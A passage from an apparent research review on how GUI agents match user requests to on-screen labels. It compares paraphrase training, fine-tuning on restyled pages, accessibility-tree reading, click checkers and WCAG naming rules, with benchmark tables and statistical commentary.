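Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using several wordings. In a simplified version of their method, the expected squared error of a training update is

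*B*/*M* + *W*/*N*

*M* is the number of wordings and *N* is the total number of attempts. *B* measures how much the ideal update differs between wordings, and *W* measures the random variation between attempts with the same wording. Sixteen attempts with one wording give an error of *B* + *W*/16, while four attempts with each of four wordings give *B*/4 + *W*/16. More attempts with a single wording, such as "delete this file", reduce only the *W* term.

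### The Any-All Gap

To measure sensitivity to wording, the team used its set of 564 controls, each with the original instruction and three paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. The Any-All Gap is the share of controls that a model finds with at least one of the four instructions but not with all four. The figures below are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Training | Original instruction | At least one of four | All four | Any-All Gap |
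|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-4B as released) | 65.3 | 73.4 | 56.0 | 17.4 |
| Supervised, both directions | 65.7 | 73.6 | 56.8 | 16.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the dataset's instructions | 67.4 | 74.5 | 58.2 | 16.3 |
| The same, with new instructions from a frozen copy of the model | 68.2 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 15.9 |
| The same, with new instructions from the current model | 68.8 | 75.2 | 60.1 | 15.1 |
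| Full BiGrounder, which also rewards the written instructions | 69.5 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 14.8 |

BiGrounder's gap is 2.6 points smaller than the original model's, or about 15 of the 564 controls. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of controls, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.2 points. Using the same controls should make the standard error smaller, but the paper reports no significance test. The steady improvement down the table makes chance a less likely explanation.

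More than a third of the reduction came from practice with the dataset's instructions alone, which lowered the gap to 16.3 points. Varied wordings and the reward for writing them account for the other 1.5 points. Most of the benefit came from controls that the model had previously found with only some wordings and now found with all of them. The share of controls that it missed with every wording fell only from 26.6% to 24.7%.

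The gap narrowed much more during training, from about 15.6 to 8.5 points, when the model was following instructions it had written itself. The two figures come from different examples, but the contrast suggests that the model partly adapted to its own phrasing. Instructions from several models, or from people, might transfer better.

The gap needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that always fails has a gap of zero. The gap also tends to grow with the number of wordings, so a gap from four instructions is hard to compare with one from two. Some mixed results could come from small variations between runs, and nobody gave the models the same instruction four times to check.

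It's also unclear how many of the 1,692 paraphrases replaced the label's own word, since the prompt for GPT-4o also included other kinds of change. In one pair shown in the paper, both versions quote the label "English" and differ mainly in how they describe the sidebar, so an agent that matches words could follow either.

Results by item type are consistent with this. On the original instructions, BiGrounder scored higher than the original model on recognizing elements (76.7% vs. 71.6%) but slightly lower on matching text (77.4% vs. 78.2%). When the correct response was to decline, BiGrounder got no items right, compared with 1.9% for the original model. An agent that always picks something will do badly when no control on the screen fits the request, or when the only match is a misleading label.

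The improvement carried over to whole tasks on ordinary software. With GPT-4o as the planner, success rose from 68.9% to 72.4% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and from 40.2% to 42.8% on OSWorld. The planner chose its own wording, so these gains are more realistic than those from a fixed list of instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model writes four instructions and makes 16 attempts for each example, but the finished model needs only one answer per click and takes no more compute to run than before.

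### Light training on altered pages

In the fine-tuning trials for GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues varied the page instead of the instruction. They rendered saved websites with new styles and button orders, smaller text or a 70% zoom, and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the results. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves the model's weights as they are and adds a small correction:

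*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* is a matrix of existing weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training would adjust 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In these trials, training adjusted 0.042% of the model's parameters.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered pages, averaged over direct and relational instructions, and the flip rate between unaltered and restyled pages. All figures are percentages.

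| Training data | Accuracy | Flip rate, direct instructions | Flip rate, relational instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| 6,500 restyled pages | 63.1 | 14.0 | 18.1 |
| 6,500 pages with small text or zoom | 63.1 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| 6,500 pages with all changes | 63.1 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| 25,000 pages, one pass | 62.9 | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| 25,000 pages, three passes | 61.4 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
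| 25,000 examples from existing datasets, one pass | 62.9 | 13.8 | 18.8 |

None of the training raised average accuracy. The losses after training on 6,500 pages are too small to mean much, because two evaluations of the untrained model differed by 0.3 points (63.0% and 63.3%). The loss after three passes through 25,000 pages is more convincing, because accuracy with direct instructions on zoomed pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2% and the same model lost about 6 points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2.

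Wang and colleagues conclude that training on more data increased the damage. But the model that saw 25,000 altered pages only once scored 62.9%, almost the same as the models trained on 6,500 pages. Repeated passes may therefore have done more harm than the additional pages.

Training on restyled pages did not make the model more consistent on them. With direct instructions, the flip rate rose from 11.2% to 14.0%, and it rose almost as much after training on ordinary data. The light training itself therefore seems to have made the model less consistent, regardless of how the training pages looked.

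### Why one method helped and the other did not

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether training on varied wording helps more than training on varied appearance. Shi and colleagues used millions of examples and started with a general model that had more room to improve on interfaces. UI-TARS-1.5 had already had extensive GUI training, so a small dataset could more easily disrupt its existing abilities than add to them.

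The training method is probably the most important difference. Supervised training rewards a model for reproducing the exact coordinates in an example, while reinforcement learning rewards any click that hits the target. Supervised training alone also did poorly in the BiGrounder experiments, where the forward-only version lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 93.5% to 90.6% and barely changed it on the benchmark the 564 controls came from. Reinforcement learning then produced most of the gains.

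The models that Wang and colleagues compared fit this explanation. GTA1-7B, which is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further reinforcement learning, followed relational instructions far better than UI-TARS-1.5-7B did. Its training data was also different, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues say only that the default training recipe failed and that others might work. Reinforcement learning on their altered pages would be a useful next experiment.

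Higher accuracy after training does not prove that a model depends less on labels, as the fine-tuned text encoder for phone apps showed. Neither experiment replaced a label with a synonym.

### Writing varied instructions in advance

A simpler approach is to generate many instructions once and use them for ordinary training. *UI-E2I-Synth* does this in three steps. A program first extracts each control's type, text and position from the data behind the interface. GPT-4o then writes explicit and implicit descriptions of the control. Finally, GPT-4o plays a user, chooses an action and turns the description into a request.

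Liu and colleagues tested the method's steps by training the same small model on 500,000 instructions of each kind. The model found 65.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot when trained on instructions from the complete method, 54.3% when the last step was left out, and 46.9% when the instructions were only the raw text and type of each control.

Almost all of the gain from training on natural requests instead of raw labels was on controls with text. On desktop programs, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 93.3% for text controls but only from 37.9% to 42.9% for icons. ScreenSpot's instructions often don't quote the label, so this is fairly good evidence that this training helps a model connect a user's words with different words on the screen. But natural requests also differ from raw labels in grammar and length, which may explain part of the gain.

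The larger model shows a similar effect on the study's own benchmark. Before training, it found 53.8% of targets with explicit instructions and 45.6% with implicit ones, a gap of 8.2 points that training halved. Although people checked its items, the benchmark came from the same pipeline as most of the training data, which probably favored the trained model.

Training the larger model took about 60 hours on 16 high-end processors, plus the cost of generating more than nine million instructions with GPT-4o. *Aria-UI* also generates varied instructions, to prepare a grounding model for the different ways planners phrase requests. BiGrounder's results suggest that instructions written during training work slightly better than those from a frozen model, but the difference in the Any-All Gap was only 0.8 points.

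### Training and changed labels

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) tested trained agents on renamed icons. Its researchers built an artificial application in which each icon leads to another screen, and gave the icons arbitrary names so that models could not use prior knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways: supervised training on recorded routes, single-turn reinforcement learning that rewarded individual clicks, and multi-turn reinforcement learning that rewarded reaching the destination. The table gives scores in percent on a part of the application held out for testing.

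| Training | Single steps, original names | Single steps, new names | Longer routes, original names | Longer routes, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.6 | 61.2 | 41.8 | 6.8 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 64.8 | 52.3 | 6.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 65.9 | 52.4 | 6.7 |

Renaming the icons lowered scores by only 3 or 4 points on single steps but nearly destroyed performance on longer routes. Small errors adding up can't explain this, because if each step became 6% less likely to succeed, a score of 52% would fall only to about 35% over seven steps. More likely, the models had memorized which named icon led toward which screen, and the new names made that knowledge useless. Changing the icons' pictures while keeping their names had almost the same effect on longer routes.

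Reinforcement learning scored better with the original names but gave no protection when they were changed. This test is much harsher than substituting a synonym, because an agent can work out that "Remove" means "Delete" but cannot infer one arbitrary name from another. The result is therefore closer to that of the nonsense-label control than to the effect of an ordinary redesign.

A direct remedy would be to vary the labels during training. A file manager's button could read "Delete", "Remove" or "Erase" in different training examples, while the request and the correct click stayed the same. The software that Wang and colleagues use to restyle saved web pages could be extended to edit the pages' text. For agents that type commands, the program that Gu and colleagues use to rename commands in tests could presumably rename them in training recordings too, so that agents didn't learn to rely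 on one name.

The main difficulty would be choosing labels that fit. A model trained to treat "Delete" and "Remove" as always equivalent would do worse in software that uses them for different actions. A developer could accept a synonym only if it matched the function that *AutoGUI* infers from a control's effects, and could include some screens on which both words appear with different effects. Apart from checking the synonyms, such training would take little more effort than training on other synthetic data.

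### Restating the request in the screen's own words

A developer can, without retraining anything, have the planner read the available labels, choose one and quote it exactly, so that the grounding model no longer has to match a synonym to the label. UGround improved when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, which suggests that this can work, although UGround's newer version did slightly worse with them.

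Chen and colleagues found that free-form reasoning before a click often lowers accuracy when they train a model with reinforcement learning. They got better results when the model instead rewrote the instruction from a useful perspective, such as the target's function or appearance, before giving the location. They report large gains across several base models.

Some failures in GUI-Perturbed show how freer reasoning can go wrong. One model, told to click the button above a date, decided that the purpose was to save an activity to favorites and looked for a heart-shaped button, although the instruction mentioned no such goal. Another model, told to click a picture labeled "Verizon", wrote that the picture was at the bottom of a section, then clicked an unrelated picture at the bottom of the screen. A restatement should therefore add only the label and keep the original request beside it,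 so that an invented goal is easier to detect.

This repair addresses a mismatch between the request and the label only if the planner interprets the label correctly. If the planner interprets "Remove" as only taking a file off a list, it will quote a different button's label, and the grounding model will accurately locate the wrong button. The repair also adds some text at each step, or an extra model call if the agent has no planner. The tests varied who wrote the instruction or how it was written, but did not change the labels.

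### Reading accessibility data before pixels

*Tactile* describes software that sits between an agent and a Mac's applications and gives the agent evidence about the screen in a fixed order of preference. The software first uses accessibility data, which can include the actions that a control supports. If that data is missing or has no useful name, it uses text recognized in the screenshot and the text's position. Where neither works, as with canvases and unlabeled icons, the agent uses vision.

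If the accessibility data shows that a button supports a press action, the software can press it directly, which avoids coordinate errors. When recognized text overlaps a button in the accessibility data, the software can combine the two into one candidate.

Researchers added Tactile to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tested it on desktop tasks. They separated tasks whose key controls had useful accessibility data from tasks that required text recognition or vision.

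| Tasks | Codex | Codex with Tactile | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% | 10.0 |
| Limited accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% | 5.6 |
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% | 8.9 |

The percentages are consistent with 62 successes in 151 tasks without Tactile and 75 in 150 with it. If those counts are right, the overall gain is about one and a half standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Only about 36 tasks had limited accessibility data, too few to establish that the gain was really smaller on those tasks.

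A second comparison covered four agents and found gains of 2 to 11 points on 96 tasks. This evidence is weaker because the score with Tactile uses the best result on each task from three settings, one of which is the agent without Tactile. The score therefore cannot fall below the baseline, and the extra attempts alone would probably raise it. *Tactile* describes it as an upper bound.

When a label changes, this order of evidence could help or hurt the agent. An outdated accessible name that still reads "Delete" would match the user's word. But if the designer has given the button a new function and forgotten to update its accessible name, the old word is more likely to mislead the agent.

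Filtering creates another risk. One Zoom screen contained 468 elements during a test, so Tactile ranks elements, partly by text relevance, and passes a shorter list to the agent. If the ranking relies on shared words, a "Remove" button could rank low or be left out when the user asks to delete a file. *Tactile* notes that filtering can drop controls that matter later, but it does not explain how the ranking treats synonyms. Developers could test this by changing a button's label and recording its position in the list.

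Reading the elements in the Zoom test took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds per screen. Building and maintaining support for each operating system is the larger burden, since the software works best on Macs and has only early support for Windows.

### Checking before and after a click

Checking a click before it happens can prevent damage that would be hard to undo. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on 260 screenshots of professional software, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The checker compared the area around the click and the agent's stated reason for clicking with stored examples of permitted and forbidden actions. It blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, taking about 14 milliseconds per click.

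Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, far more than in normal use. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks and 100 are wrong. At the measured rates, the checker would block about 87 of the wrong clicks and 101 of the right ones, so more than half of the clicks it blocked would be right. In a task that needs ten correct clicks, it would block at least one of them about 70% of the time, assuming independent errors. Checking only actions with serious consequences, such as deletion or payment, therefore makes more sense.

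The test did not change labels. A checker that relies on stored examples could itself fail on a new label, for example by blocking a "Remove" button because its examples all use "Delete". Someone also has to collect suitable examples for each setting, which is probably a bigger burden than the computing time.

A check after the click, such as the verify stage in *Tactile*, can catch an error whatever its cause, including a misunderstood synonym. It could also expose the silent failures of stored programs. However, the agent has to look at the screen again after each action, which takes time, and some applications show no reliable sign of what happened.

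A check that runs only after a permanent deletion may catch the error too late. Tactile's policy for risky actions that affect the outside world is to locate the control, prepare the action, verify it and only then submit. The published results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from verification. A test with misleading labels would be especially informative, because it may be impossible to tell that a label was wrong until the result is visible.

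### Rules for consistent and matching names

Software makers can also fix part of the problem in the interface itself. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2, has two relevant rules, both written for people with disabilities.

Rule 3.2.4 requires components with the same function to be identified consistently across a set of web pages. A site that labels the same action "Delete" on one page and "Remove" on another would normally break it. On a site that complies, an agent that has learned a label on one page could use it on another. The rule does not cover differences between companies. It also allows a redesign that replaces "Delete" with "Remove" everywhere, so it does not help a user who keeps saying "delete" afterward.

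Rule 2.5.3, on labels in names, requires a control's accessible name to contain its visible text. One purpose is to let people who control a computer by voice say the words they see. A button that reads "Remove" can have the accessible name "Remove" or "Remove report.pdf", but not "Delete". For agents, the rule reduces conflicts between the screenshot and the accessibility tree, but it doesn't help them connect "Remove" with a request to delete.

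The rule also allows a longer accessible name, such as "Remove file (delete permanently)", so that an agent reading the accessibility tree would see both "remove" and "delete". Screen reader users would have to listen to the longer name every time, so it may be better to put the explanation in a separate description, which they can often skip.

The evidence that these rules help agents is indirect. In the Codex test, even without Tactile, the agent did better on tasks with useful accessibility data (45.2%) than on tasks without it (27.8%). But the first group may have been easier for other reasons, and the researchers sorted tasks by whether key controls had usable data, not by whether their names followed the two rules. On live websites, mismatched names rarely misled models that saw both the screenshot and the code, so the second rule may matter most to agents that rely on the tree alone.

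A direct test would give agents identical tasks in two copies of the same application, one with consistent and matching names and one without. Providing such names takes little work when a team chooses them at the start, but more in old software, where manuals, translations and automated tests may all depend on the existing words.
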